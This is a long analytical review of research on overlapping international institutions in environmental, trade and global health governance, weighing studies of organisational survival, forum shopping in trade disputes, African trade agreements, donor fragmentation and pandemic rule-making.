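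The logic is plausible. If one organisation ran everything and the United States paid a large share of its budget, an American exit would damage work on whales, ozone and toxic waste all at once. With separate treaties, secretariats and funds, the damage is confined to fewer issues. Carattini and colleagues provide a loosely related test. When they deleted all treaties sponsored by the United Nations and its agencies, the remaining ones still connected the whole network of countries from about 1990 to 2015. The network's structure therefore did not depend on a single sponsor, though the test measured links between signatories, not money or political will.

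The environmental complex may also have coped because it depended little on the United States. Carattini and colleagues found that European countries, not the United States, were at its centre, and the United States never ratified the Biodiversity Convention or the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. A system that had worked around American absence for decades would probably survive more of it, whether or not it was a regime complex. Separating the two explanations would require an equally decentralised complex that depended on the United States, or a centralised one that did not.

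Timing is a further difficulty. Morin and Kim's article appeared in November 2025, less than a year into the second Trump administration, and they write only that complexity "may now prove" to be the system's greatest strength. Sun and Yitong (2025), in *Global climate governance remains resilient under Trump 2.0*, are more definite. They argue that the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, cancellation of its international climate finance programme and support for oil and gas exploration cannot reverse the worldwide move to net-zero emissions, because climate governance has many centres. It was early to be so sure, since lost funding may lead to cancelled projects within months but could take many years to affect emissions.

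One of the two scholars behind the argument for stability is much less positive about results. In October 2025, a few weeks before that article, *Environmental treaties are paralysed* (Kim and Bridgewater, 2025) called for a standing process, mandated by governments, to assess whether environmental treaties and their related bodies are fit for purpose. The two positions are compatible, because a set of treaties can be both paralysed and very durable.

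The two conditions may have a common cause. Hollway judges a system's complexity by how much its parts depend on each other, and a shock that stays in one part suggests that they depend on each other rather little. If so, this looseness protects the environmental complex from shocks, but it would also stop a success in one treaty from spreading to the next.

### Why overlapping organisations live longer

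The evidence on survival is much better for single organisations. In *Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations*, Reinsberg (2025) followed 534 organisations founded between 1815 and 2014, in all policy areas. Reinsberg counts an organisation as surviving if it has at least three member states, meets at least once every ten years and has a permanent secretariat. By this standard, 395 of them (74 per cent) survived to 2014.

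Theories borrowed from ecology predict that overlap leads organisations to close, because similar bodies compete for the same limited money and attention and the less fit ones do not survive. Reinsberg instead expected overlap to help organisations survive. Governments can use similar organisations for forum shopping, so they have a reason to keep several going, and closing one requires its members to agree. Secretariats with similar work might also support and learn from each other.

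The study's measure of overlap differs from Haftel and Lenz's because it leaves out membership at first. It compares organisations on nine policy areas and on eight tasks, such as funding, monitoring and setting standards. For each list, the similarity of two organisations is:

Similarity = shared items ÷ √(items of A × items of B)

If one organisation does two of the eight tasks and another does all eight, they share two, and their similarity in tasks is 2 ÷ √16, or 0.5. If both work only on the environment, their similarity in policy areas is 1. Multiplying these similarities gives a functional overlap of 0.5. Reinsberg then averages an organisation's overlap with every other organisation that existed at the time.

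Organisations that overlapped more with others when they were founded were more likely to survive. In a model with controls, moving from the lowest overlap in the sample to the highest raised the predicted chance of survival from 57.5 to 89.7 per cent. The margins of error are wide, roughly 41 to 74 per cent for the lowest overlap and 81 to 99 per cent for the highest, and few organisations are at either extreme. Among organisations that did not survive, the same change in overlap was associated with lasting about 19 years longer.

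Reinsberg then split the measure by whether organisations had members in common. Only overlap between organisations with common members predicted survival, which fits forum shopping better than secretariats supporting one another. The effect also appeared only where the number of major powers (the G7 countries, China and Russia) in the organisations concerned was above the median.

A second analysis, which follows each organisation year by year, gives a similar result but is less persuasive than the analysis of overlap at founding. Policy areas and tasks are fixed in the data, so an organisation's overlap changes only when others are founded or die. If an upheaval destroys several similar bodies within a few years, as happened to Soviet-led organisations around 1991, each death lowers the measured overlap of those that remain, and some of those then die too. Falling overlap and death would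 then be correlated without one causing the other. Controls for period and region should remove part of this correlation, and the analysis of overlap at founding avoids the problem. However, states may still have founded more organisations where they expected lasting demand, and Reinsberg says that the tests are not causal.

These results fit awkwardly with the idea of a complex that is too complicated to fail, although they appear to support it. Reinsberg argues that organisations survive because powerful states find it useful to have a choice among them, whereas Morin and Kim are concerned with what happens when the most powerful state loses interest. If overlapping bodies survive because major powers use them for forum shopping, they ought to be less protected when one of those powers leaves. The other powers might have enough reasons of their own to stay. Reinsberg's main result also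 held after controlling for American membership, but an organisation without American members differs from one that has just lost them.

Survival is weak evidence of effectiveness in any case. Political scientists call an organisation a zombie if it continues to exist but achieves little. Of the 43 regional economic organisations for which Reinsberg had data, 35 had been zombies in at least one year. Overlap made this more likely in organisations controlled by less powerful states and less likely in those controlled by major powers. However, only eight organisations had never been zombies, so the contrast depends on very few cases. Not being a zombie is also a low standard that falls well short of evidence of impact.

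If the forum-shopping explanation is right, an organisation's survival is even weaker evidence that it gets good results. A government may keep an organisation going because it offers a lenient alternative to a stricter one. Conversely, an organisation can close because it has finished its work or because its members have merged it into a better one. Reinsberg found no consistent relationship between overlap and these two kinds of closure.

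### Two centuries of water rules in six countries

Bolognesi and Nahrath (2020), in *Environmental Governance Dynamics*, reach a less favourable conclusion from a much longer series on water-use rules in the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Spain, Italy and Switzerland. These national regimes combine public policies with property rights under one state, so they are not regime complexes in the international sense. The mechanism could still be relevant, because it concerns what happens when governments keep adding new rules to existing ones.

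They describe each regime by its extent, meaning how many uses of water it regulates, and its coherence, meaning how clear and compatible the rules are. The combination is integration:

Integration = extent × coherence

New rules increase extent by closing gaps. But each one may clash with existing rules, and the number of possible clashes grows faster than the number of rules. Bolognesi and Nahrath focus mainly on clashes between public policies and property rights, and call the resulting costs transversal transaction costs.

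The clearest example is Swiss land-use planning. A 1969 reform gave the federal state responsibilities for it, and also guaranteed ownership and required compensation for owners whose rights a plan severely restricted. Both parts were sensible on their own, but together they made strict zoning expensive, because municipalities had to make the plans and pay the compensation without being given a tax to fund it. Many disputes ended up in court. In French water supply, the problem was a set of 17 performance indicators, introduced in 2007, which some local operators were not organised to report.

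From this mechanism they predict an S-shaped path. Early rules achieve little, later ones achieve a lot, and eventually the extra conflict cancels the benefit of each addition. They call this last stage the institutional complexity trap. Their formula, where *r* stands for the amount of regulation, is:

Integration = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1/*r*))

Doubling *r* from 0.5 to 1 raises integration from about 0.12 to 0.27. Doubling it from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.03, and no amount of regulation raises integration above 0.5. The trap is built into the formula, which expresses the hypothesis, so only the historical record can support the hypothesis.

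Bolognesi and Nahrath used an earlier European project in which experts had divided each country's history into five or six phases and judged extent and integration in each. They converted these judgements into scores from 0 to 10, which gave 31 pairs of scores. The stated period is 1750 to 2004, but the earliest phase listed begins in 1789, in France. Integration rose with extent in all six countries, but more slowly at high levels of extent. In the Netherlands and France, whose regimes are among the oldest, the curve was almost flat by the end. No country reached full integration.

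The scores do flatten, but the scoring method may have helped create this pattern. The integration scale has no category at its midpoint, so a regime that moves from "high simple" to "low complexity" jumps from 3.75 to 6.25, twice the usual step. That makes the middle of the curve steeper and the end look flatter by comparison. The paper also draws smooth curves through what were only a few steps per country. Because extent is part of the definition of integration, the two were bound to be related.

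The researchers did not score coherence over time, because the experts had used only three levels for it. The claim that the slowdown was caused by clashes with property rights therefore rests on the case studies and the wider literature. The slowdown could have other causes. For example, governments may have regulated the easy uses of water first and left the hard ones, such as pollution from farming, until last, which would have slowed progress even if every new rule had fitted with the old ones.

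Publicity for the study overstated its findings. WaterWorld's *Water governance* (2020), a reprint of a University of Geneva press release, says that positive and negative effects balance "until the system falls apart". Bolognesi and Nahrath found no such collapse in their data, only diminishing returns with at most a slight decline at the end. They also measured experts' judgments of the quality of governance, not water quality. They mention that only 40 per cent of Europe's surface waters are in good ecological condition, but without an estimate of conditions under fewer rules, this figure cannot show that the later rules brought no benefit.

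It is uncertain how far the trap extends to international regimes. A national parliament can rewrite two conflicting laws, and a court can decide which one prevails. International complexes seldom have either institution, so their contradictions might last longer. But the trap might also be weaker internationally, because many of the costs in this study come from private property rights, which most environmental treaties leave to national law, and because states can decline to join a treaty, while Swiss municipalities must follow federal law. Even in Switzerland, central authority did not guarantee a quick repair. Half a century after the Swiss reform, landowners and municipalities still depended on the Federal Court's case law to know when a planning restriction counted as expropriation.

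## Statistical studies of overlapping trade agreements

Studies of trade avoid one problem of the environmental studies, which had to match overlap between institutions with pollution in single countries. Agreements, exports and disputes all involve identifiable pairs of countries, so a researcher can count the agreements that Ghana and Nigeria share and compare that number with how much one exports to the other. The records are also unusually good. Governments publish their treaties and tariff rates, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) compiles exports by destination, and the WTO numbers every dispute. *Settling Disputes at the WTO* (Johannesson 2018) uses a data set of the disputes from 1995 to 2016.

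Most of this research concerns preferential trade agreements, whose members charge each other lower tariffs than they charge outsiders. WTO rules normally require equal treatment of all members but allow these agreements as an exception. *Friendship and Trade Agreements* (Stiller, Milewicz and Snidal 2025) reports that every WTO member has signed at least one. Nearly all of these agreements have their own dispute procedure, so two governments in a dispute can often use either that procedure or the WTO's.

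### Where to file a complaint

Forum shopping sounds like a search for the friendliest judge. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, argues that complainants also think about later cases. A complainant can file regionally, file at the WTO or not file at all. WTO panels have no formal duty to follow earlier rulings, but they usually do, so a victory there can help the complainant against any other member. It can also help any other member against the complainant. A regional ruling has both effects on a smaller scale. In simplified form:

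Value of filing = gain from this case + later cases the precedent helps the complainant win − later cases it helps others win against the complainant

Suppose a government wants to challenge a type of import restriction, and winning in either court would be worth 10. This figure is invented, as are the others, which depend on how much the government uses the same restriction itself.

| The complainant's own use of the restriction | Regional court | WTO | Best choice |
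|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly any | 10 + 2 − 1 = 11 | 10 + 12 − 4 = 18 | WTO |
| Only against countries outside the region | 10 + 2 − 1 = 11 | 10 + 12 − 20 = 2 | Regional court |
| Against everyone | 10 + 2 − 16 = −4 | 10 + 12 − 25 = −3 | Do not file |

If governments cared only about the present case, they would be indifferent between the two courts in every row.

One of Busch's two cases concerns a safeguard, a temporary tariff to protect a struggling industry, that the United States put on brooms made from a plant called broomcorn in 1996. Leal-Arcas points out in *Choice of Jurisdiction in International Trade Disputes* that Mexico, which exported such brooms, could have complained either at the WTO or under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). It chose NAFTA. A NAFTA precedent on safeguards would affect Mexico's relations with only two countries, while a WTO precedent could have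 helped any exporter that later faced a Mexican safeguard. The choice therefore makes sense on Busch's model if Mexico wanted to keep safeguards available against the rest of the world.

The other case went the opposite way. When Canada taxed magazines that combined American articles with Canadian advertising, the United States complained to the WTO, where a win could also set a useful precedent against other governments that protect their national culture. But NAFTA exempted cultural industries, so the United States probably had a better chance of winning at the WTO as well. Separating the two motives would require many disputes in which one forum offered the better chance of winning and the other offered the more useful precedent.

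Simple comparisons between courts are also misleading because governments choose which court to use. Davis (2009) argues in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy* that WTO rules against coercion outside the organisation push the hardest disputes into its procedures, while governments settle easier ones elsewhere. The WTO could therefore have a lower compliance rate than a regional court even if it were better at getting states to comply.

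Busch wrote when the WTO still had a working appeals court. *Political underpinnings of WTO's partial resilience in the post-Trump era* recounts how the first Trump administration left that court defunct by blocking the appointment of new judges. A losing government could then file an appeal that nobody would hear, which made a WTO victory less valuable, both in itself and as a precedent. This could provide a fairly clean test of Busch's argument, because the United States objected to the appeals court for reasons that had little to do with any particular regional agreement. If precedent matters as much as Busch believes, complainants with a regional alternative should have moved away from the WTO most in the disputes where they had the most to gain from a global precedent.

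### What a count of disputes measures

Gomez-Mera and Molinari (2014), in *Overlapping Institutions, Learning, and Dispute Initiation in Regional Trade Agreements*, study the number of disputes using evidence from South America. In theory, overlap and learning could each raise or lower that number. A second court may draw cases away from the first or give the loser another try. Experience makes the next case cheaper to prepare, but it also helps both sides predict what a court will decide, which makes settling easier.

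The sign of the effect also would not show whether governance had improved. Suppose that members of one agreement break its rules 100 times a year and their partners file five complaints, while members of another break its rules 20 times and their partners file ten complaints. A researcher who saw only the disputes would probably think the second agreement was more troubled, even though its members break the rules a fifth as often. Nobody has a full count of violations, because many come to light only when somebody complains.

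South American disputes are hard to classify even one at a time. Gómez-Mera (2015), in *La complejidad del régimen internacional y la gobernanza regional*, describes a dispute over Chile's price bands, a system of import duties that vary with world prices. Argentina won a case under an agreement between Chile and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, and went to the WTO when Chile did not comply. Soon afterwards Chile brought its own WTO case against Argentine restrictions on canned peaches, which many in Argentina saw as revenge. Argentina's WTO filing was a sign of both enforcement and failure, because Argentina was trying to enforce a ruling that Chile had ignored. Chile won the peach case, so a retaliatory filing may also enforce a rule.

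Brazil's dispute with Argentina over poultry is easier to read as forum shopping. Brazil lost in Mercosur, then challenged the same measure at the WTO and won. The WTO panel rejected Argentina's argument that it should take the Mercosur ruling into account. A data set that covered only one of the two forums would miss one of the rulings and might record the wrong winner.

Low counts of formal disputes are just as hard to interpret. Governments hardly ever use the formal procedures in preferential trade agreements, even though deeper trade ties should produce more friction. Stiller, Milewicz and Snidal argue that these agreements bring together officials who get to know each other and deal with problems before anyone files a case. A Chilean negotiator told them that "we don't even call them disputes, we call them disagreements". On this account, the formal procedure still matters because officials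 bargain knowing that a case could follow.

Some of their evidence fits this well. Agreements that let private firms or supervisory bodies bring cases usually see many more of them, so there are probably plenty of grievances that governments choose not to pursue. The outcomes are less clear. At the WTO, the parties have settled or withdrawn about 120 disputes, while another 99 have remained at the consultation stage for more than 20 years. Some of those complainants may have got what they wanted, and others may have given up.

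A government can also keep the count low by obstructing cases. Mexico tried to bring a NAFTA case over access to the American sugar market, but the United States avoided agreeing on panellists, so the case could not proceed. Mexico retaliated with a discriminatory 20 per cent tax on soft drinks. The United States challenged the tax at the WTO, which rejected Mexico's request to leave the whole matter to NAFTA and ruled against it. The record therefore shows one WTO ruling against Mexico and no NAFTA ruling. Gantz (2007), in *Dispute Settlement under FTAs and the WTO*, knew of no dispute between governments that had reached arbitration under the newer American trade agreements. That may be because officials were on good terms, because nobody expected the procedure to work, or because the agreements were too new.

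### Countries that share several agreements

Trade flows are a better measure in one respect, because customs offices record them whether or not anyone complains. The standard tool is the gravity model, which predicts that two countries trade more when their economies are larger and less when they are farther apart. Researchers add other influences to the model, such as a common language or a shared trade agreement, and estimate how much each changes trade.

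A 2004 count by the UN Economic Commission for Africa found that 47 of 53 African countries belonged to more than one regional agreement. Many economists expected such overlap, which critics call a "spaghetti bowl", to hold back trade. A country that joins a second agreement has more meetings to attend, and its customs officers must apply a second schedule of tariff cuts and a second set of rules of origin, which determine whether a product counts as coming from a member country and so qualifies for the lower tariff.

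Afesorgbor and van Bergeijk (2014), in *Measuring multi-membership in economic integration and its trade-impact*, compared two blocs with no members in common, the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) and the Southern African Development Community (SADC). They expected further shared memberships to raise trade in ECOWAS and lower it in SADC. Smaller groups in West Africa mostly work towards the same ends as ECOWAS, and the largest of them has agreed common rules of origin and customs forms with it. SADC members also belong to competing blocs, whose members are mostly outside SADC, and the largest of these blocs has entirely different rules of origin from SADC's. In Henning and Pratt's terms, West Africa has more hierarchy.

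Their data cover exports among 25 countries from 1980 to 2006, with 12,833 observations. The key variable is the number of agreements to which both countries belong. As in Böhmelt's study of air quality, the model compares each unit, here a pair of countries, only with itself over time. For the whole sample, the coefficient on shared agreements is 1.272. Afesorgbor and van Bergeijk read this as a 1.27 per cent increase in trade, but their model is exponential, so the conversion is:

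Percentage change = (e^1.272 − 1) × 100 ≈ 257

One more shared agreement is associated with trade about 3.6 times as high. For ECOWAS the coefficient is 1.212, which corresponds to an increase in trade of about 236 per cent. For SADC it is 0.536, or an increase of about 71 per cent, but this is not statistically significant.

An increase of 257 per cent is hard to believe, particularly for agreements that governments often fail to implement. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 47 to 765 per cent. If the estimates for the two blocs are roughly independent, the gap between them is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. Afesorgbor and van Bergeijk conclude that conflicting rules hamper SADC and that their estimates bear this out, but the SADC coefficient is positive and might be zero, so it is poor evidence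 of the harm they expected.

Part of the trouble is that the study's list of West African agreements gives a committee on drought in the Sahel the same weight as a customs union. By the study's founding dates, only one of the five smaller West African bodies, the West African Monetary Zone, began within the period studied. It was founded in 2000, and its members planned a common currency. Because the estimate depends only on pairs of countries whose number of shared agreements changed, much of the ECOWAS result presumably rests on this group and on countries that joined the older bodies late. Nigeria and Sierra Leone, both members of the Zone, would probably have traded more anyway, since Nigeria's oil exports rose in value as oil prices climbed after 2000 and Sierra Leone's civil war ended in 2002.

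Other studies of Africa also find a benefit. An earlier paper by the same two economists, *Multi-membership and the effectiveness of regional trade agreements* (2011), found the same contrast between the blocs in data on 35 countries from 1995 to 2006. Ngepah and Udeagha (2019), in *Supplementary Trade Benefits of Multi-Memberships in African Regional Trade Agreements*, studied 53 African countries from 1995 to 2014. They measured multiple membership in three ways, and each measure was associated with additional trade, which grew with the number of memberships. These findings make it less likely that the positive result is specific to one sample, but they aren't fully independent confirmation because the studies share many countries and years and use the same type of model.

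Chacha found the opposite in *Regional integration and the challenge of overlapping memberships on trade*. Afesorgbor and van Bergeijk report that a one-unit rise in Chacha's index of overlap went with a fall of 0.73 percentage points in trade within an agreement. The two studies could both be right, because Chacha measured overlap for whole agreements, whereas Afesorgbor and van Bergeijk measured it for pairs of countries. For example, a bloc's members might trade 100 with each other and 100 with the rest of the world. If two of them join a second bloc, and their trade with each other rises by 10 and with new partners by 50, the pair trades more, but the first bloc's share of its members' trade drops from 50 to 42 per cent.

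### Whether the costs show up

Counting shared agreements is also a poor way to test the spaghetti-bowl complaint that overlapping agreements burden countries with multiple sets of rules. Tanzania belongs to SADC and the East African Community, and Zambia to SADC and the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa, so each has to run two sets of rules. But they share only SADC, so their count is one, the same as if neither had joined anything else. The burden depends on all of a country's memberships, including those its partner doesn't share. One of Ngepah and Udeagha's measures, the number of memberships held by countries within each bloc, comes closer to capturing it.

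Trade figures give only the net effect of overlapping agreements. Gómez-Mera describes how the agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic left earlier agreements in force to ease the move to the new one. Two sets of rules of origin therefore apply to some products, and firms can choose between them. A firm that would fail one test can pass the other and export more, but customs officers have to know both. The overlap increases both trade and paperwork, and a gravity model would capture only their combined effect. Latin American leaders also held 28 summits of their various regional organisations in 2008 and 2009, which mostly had little effect on their response to the financial crisis, and it is hard to see where the burden of those summits would appear in export data.

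A more direct test would compare a country before and after it joined a second agreement, measuring how long goods wait at the border or how often exporters claim the lower tariff. If many exporters pay the full tariff to avoid the forms, the critics are partly right, even where total trade is rising.

### Which came first

Countries that already trade a lot have more reason to sign agreements with each other. Afesorgbor and van Bergeijk think this is unlikely to explain their results, because trade within African regions was only 3 per cent of the total in 1970 and because geography and politics largely decided who joined. The first reason is not very strong, because the pairs that trade most can still be the ones that sign even when trade is low on average. Politics may even be another source of bias, since political friendship can lead to both a treaty and a reopened border.

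Comparing each pair of trading partners with itself over time removes the effect of anything permanent about their relationship. In southern Africa, this makes the apparent harm from extra agreements disappear. SADC pairs with one shared agreement had average exports of $50 million a year, against $9 million for those with two and $3 million for those with three. The IMF data combine South Africa with the neighbours in its customs union, and South Africa belonged to none of the rival blocs, so its very large exports probably all fall in the first group. The method can't remove the effect of changes already under way in a relationship, such as two governments drawing closer for several years before they sign.

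In Latin America the selection effect may work in the opposite direction. Gómez-Mera argues that overlapping agreements have weakened compliance there, but also that they are themselves largely a result of weak commitment. Governments launched new and vaguer projects while work in Mercosur and the older Andean Community was still unfinished. Some of the poor implementation would therefore probably have happened without the overlap.

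### More trade and better governance

If the African estimates are right, overlap changes behaviour by raising trade, which many exporters welcome. But more trade does not necessarily mean that trade is better governed or that countries are richer. An agreement can leave a country worse off through what economists call trade diversion. Suppose a country can buy sugar from the cheapest foreign producer for 100 and charges a tariff of 20, so its shops pay 120. If a new partner sells sugar at 110 without a tariff, the shops switch and trade between the partners rises. The shops save 10, but the treasury loses 20 in tariff revenue, and the country as a whole now pays 110 abroad for what used to cost it 100.

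Ngepah and Udeagha also conclude from their estimates that multiple membership is only second best to a fully integrated Africa. They may be right, but their data include no fully integrated Africa for comparison. Gravity models compare pairs of countries that share more agreements with pairs that share fewer, which leaves open whether one continental agreement would work better than several regional ones.

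Good relations within an agreement can also harm outsiders. Stiller, Milewicz and Snidal note that partners who settle a dispute privately can give each other favours that break the WTO's rule of equal treatment, because the countries that lose out never hear of the deal. Trade between the partners would rise and the number of disputes would stay low, so both of the usual measures would show an improvement.

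Bilateral agreements can damage a regional bloc more openly. Venezuela left the Andean Community because Colombia and Peru had negotiated free-trade deals with the United States, a far larger market than their neighbours could offer. More than a decade later, *Desafíos del Comercio Internacional y la Integración Andina* (2026) still treats bilateral deals as a threat to the bloc's unity and presents the bloc's court as a way to help preserve it.

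## Health: studies of donor fragmentation and pandemic rule-making

Health looks like a promising subject for testing whether overlapping institutions improve people's lives, because a fall in infant deaths is clearly good, whereas trade can grow without leaving a country better off.

Global health also has many institutions. The WHO, which was founded in 1948 and has 194 members, sets international health rules and advises governments. The World Bank finances health programmes in the poorest countries through its International Development Association. Among the large funds, the Global Fund pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and Gavi pays for vaccines. Rich governments also run their own programmes. The WTO and WIPO govern medicine patents, which affect what everyone else can afford to buy. Health aid grew from under $6 billion in 1990 to almost $28 billion in 2011. *Measuring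 development assistance for health systems strengthening and health security* estimates that the World Bank's association provided 41.3 per cent of multilateral aid for general health systems in 2015, and the WHO 21.2 per cent.

Some researchers studying the health regime complex have tested whether countries with more donors have worse health. Others have followed the negotiations over vaccine patents and pandemic rules.

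### Why many donors might be a problem

*Responses to donor proliferation in Ghana's health sector* lists the suspected harms of having many donors. Dealing with them takes more of a government's time and money. Donors and officials may have less incentive to perform well, the civil service may lose staff and skills, and corruption may increase. These concerns helped motivate the Paris Declaration of 2005 and the Accra Agenda for Action of 2008, in which donors promised to coordinate and to work through the recipient country's own systems. The Center for Global Development's *Reimagining Global Health Financing* still describes health aid as split among many organisations, at a heavy administrative cost.

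The same report identifies volatility as another problem with health aid, since funding for essential services can end when a donor loses interest. That is an argument for having several donors. If ten donors each pay a tenth of a vaccination budget and one leaves, the country keeps 90 per cent of the money. If two donors pay half each and one leaves, it keeps only 50 per cent. The extra donors may be a nuisance in most years but protect the budget when one leaves, provided that they don't all leave together.

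### Counting donors and measuring their shares

Aid economists use "fragmentation" differently from scholars of regime complexes. They mean that several donors share the funding, whether or not those donors coordinate. The usual index comes from research on market concentration:

Donor fragmentation = 1 − the sum of the donors' squared shares of aid

Donor fragmentation can be measured as the chance that two dollars of aid, picked at random, came from different donors. For two equal donors, it is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.5. For ten equal donors, it is 1 − (10 × 0.1²), or 0.9. Ten donors can score lower than two equal donors if the ten give sufficiently unequal shares.

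| Donors | How they share the aid | Donor fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% each | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% each | 0.90 |
| 2 | 90% and 10% | 0.18 |
| 10 | One gives 91%, the others 1% each | 0.17 |

The country in the last row has ten donors, but its aid is less fragmented than that of either country with two. Economists call a growing number of donors proliferation, to distinguish it from fragmentation. Proliferation could do damage by adding meetings and forms, while fragmentation could leave no single donor with a large enough stake to worry about whether the health system works as a whole.

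### A null result for health

Pallas and Ruger (2017), in *Effects of donor proliferation in development aid for health*, reviewed the literature to build a framework of how extra donors might affect health programmes. They also ran a regression covering 139 countries from 1995 to 2010, when health aid and the number of donors both grew quickly. *Cross-Country Analysis on Donor Proliferation* describes this as the first test of donor proliferation's effects in the health sector. They divided the aid into general and basic health, population and reproductive health, and water and sanitation. They found no statistically significant relationship between donor proliferation and either health services or health outcomes.

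How reassuring a null result is depends on how precise the estimate is. Suppose a regression finds that each extra donor lowers a country's child vaccination rate by 0.1 percentage points. If the confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 0.1, any harm is small. If it runs from −4 to 3.8, the harm could be severe. Neither result is statistically significant, so neither supports the pessimists, but only the first is evidence against them.

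Selection effects make the estimate harder to interpret. *Measuring development assistance* found that countries with higher maternal mortality received more aid for their health systems, presumably because donors go where the need is greatest. A simple comparison would therefore make donors look harmful. If donors instead preferred well-run countries, where programmes are more likely to succeed, the comparison would make them look more helpful than they are.

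New donors also tend to bring new money. A country that gains five donors and twice as much aid may well become healthier, even if the same money from one donor would have done more good. The relevant comparison for the Paris Declaration is between the same amount of aid from many donors and from one, which requires countries where the number of donors changed but the amount of aid did not.

An average can also hide opposite effects in different places. *Aid fragmentation and aid effectiveness*, by Dreher, Kai Gehring and Michaelowa, summarises research on aid in general, on which the three also published a study with Spörri in 2017. (Thomas Gehring, who writes on the division of labour among institutions, is a different person.) It reports few harmful effects on economic growth, school enrolment or the quality of the bureaucracy, except in countries without adequate administrative capacity.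 The exception fits the complaint about paperwork, because a large health ministry can cope with ten reporting systems and a tiny one can't. But countries with weak administrations often have other troubles, such as war, which could both attract many donors and worsen these outcomes. The three outcomes also don't measure health.

### Donors as a proxy for a regime complex

The number of donors is a fairly weak proxy for a regime complex. Suppose two countries each have ten equal donors. In the first, all ten accept the health ministry's plan and read the same annual report. In the second, each donor has its own plan, clinics and report. Both countries score 0.9, although the first has a clear hierarchy and the second has the kind of fragmentation that worries the pessimists. The promises donors made in Paris and Accra were meant to make the second kind of country more like the first, but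 the index would not change if they succeeded.

The index also excludes institutions that make rules but give no aid. If the WTO tightened its patent rules and the price of a medicine doubled, donor fragmentation would stay the same.

### Vaccine patents in the pandemic

Fernández and Heinzel (2025), in *The Intellectual Property and Public Health Regime Complex*, treat the WHO, WIPO and the WTO as one regime complex and trace its effect on access to vaccines through official documents, minutes of meetings, public statements and interviews. They conclude that complexity has "often been detrimental across the board". The most common problem they find is that rich countries have redirected debates about public health, the WHO's main concern, into narrower debates about patents at WIPO and the WTO. Their view is gloomier than that of Thomas Gehring and Faude, who see a productive division of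 labour between WIPO and the WTO.

The history includes some small victories for poorer countries. Under TRIPS, a government can issue a compulsory licence, which lets a firm make a patented medicine without the owner's consent. At first, firms had to supply these medicines mainly to the home market, which did little for countries without a drug industry. In 2003 WTO members agreed to waive this restriction under certain conditions, and an amendment making the waiver permanent took effect in 2017. Critics call the conditions cumbersome, and countries have used the procedure only once. It may still have strengthened poorer countries' position in price negotiations, an effect that the number of licences would not show.

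The United States and the European Union have pushed in the opposite direction, using trade agreements outside the WTO to obtain stricter patent protection than TRIPS requires. TRIPS makes no exception for such agreements, so a country that promises stronger protection to one partner must extend it to every WTO member. This is one of the clearest ways that overlap can change rules.

But changing forums does not always work. After the WTO affirmed in 2001 that governments could act to protect public health, rich countries went back to WIPO to seek a treaty with higher patent standards. Argentina and Brazil responded by proposing that WIPO give more weight to development. The treaty talks stopped in 2006, and WIPO adopted the development agenda a year later.

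In 2020 India and South Africa proposed that the WTO suspend intellectual property rules for COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments. Another 63 countries later co-sponsored the proposal. The European Union led the opposition, arguing that a shortage of factories, supply chain problems and trade restrictions were bigger obstacles. The 2022 compromise covered only vaccine patents, and later efforts to add tests and treatments failed.

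Meanwhile, the WHO and its partners set up COVAX, a scheme for buying vaccines jointly, and a centre in South Africa to teach poorer countries to make mRNA vaccines. COVAX aimed to distribute 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but had delivered only about 1.5 billion by the middle of 2022. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech refused to license their technology, so the centre had to rely on public data and reverse engineering, and it never produced COVID-19 vaccines at scale. A year after regulators approved the first vaccines, 72 per cent of people in Western Europe were fully vaccinated, compared with 4 per cent in Western Africa.

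Fernández and Heinzel point out that both schemes let rich countries keep their position on patents while pursuing other ways to improve access. COVAX may have taken pressure off the WTO, but it also got vaccines to people while the WTO was blocked. Whether it helped or hindered overall depends on what the European Union would have done without it. The WTO decides by consensus, so the Union could have kept refusing a patent waiver. Even an early waiver would probably have produced few extra doses in 2021, because vaccine makers need know-how that can take months or years to transfer. COVAX therefore seems to have helped more than it hindered, at least in that first year.

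Some of the failure had little to do with overlapping institutions. Rich governments signed their own contracts with manufacturers and outbid COVAX for early doses. India, which had co-sponsored the waiver, restricted exports of the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine made by its Serum Institute. A single world authority for health and patents would have faced the same scramble for doses unless governments had let it seize or allocate them, which is hard to imagine.

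The three organisations have tried to coordinate. They published joint studies in 2013 and 2020, and during the pandemic they set up a platform through which countries could request technical help. No country had used the platform when Fernández and Heinzel wrote, so this output had not yet produced an outcome.

### The Pandemic Agreement

Fernández and Heinzel's second health report, *The WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2025), examines how governments rewrote the rules after COVID-19, who the key actors were and what might obstruct the new treaty. The existing International Health Regulations, which require countries to report and respond to outbreaks, had not given governments enough reason to report early. WHO members therefore negotiated amendments to the Regulations and a new treaty in parallel. Schmidtke and Hofmann include health cases in a wider synthesis.

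Governments finished amending the Regulations in 2024, but the treaty took longer. The Global Observatory's *A New Pandemic Agreement* (2025) recounts that the treaty's negotiators started from scratch, aimed to finish in two years and soon deadlocked. The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members sit, adopted the treaty on 20 May 2025, after about three years of talks and about a year later than planned. It is hard to say whether a single negotiation would have been faster. Two sets of meetings strain small delegations, but combining the two negotiations might have delayed the amendments.

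The effect on ambition is easier to trace. The amended Regulations are vague about fair access to vaccines and other health products because governments expected the treaty to deal with the details. The treaty then left its most contested bargain to an annex. Under this bargain, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences in return for access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. So governments could complete each text partly by leaving the hardest question to the next one. Parallel negotiations made this easier, though a single negotiation might have produced either a stronger bargain or no text at all.

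The WTO also affected the talks without taking part. Fernández and Heinzel found that the European Union, the United States and the drug industry all wanted to keep patent discussions out of the WHO. Poorer countries wanted firm guarantees on technology transfer but got weaker commitments. The WTO's existence gave their opponents a respectable reason to refuse, but those opponents would have had a commercial interest in refusing wherever the talks were held.

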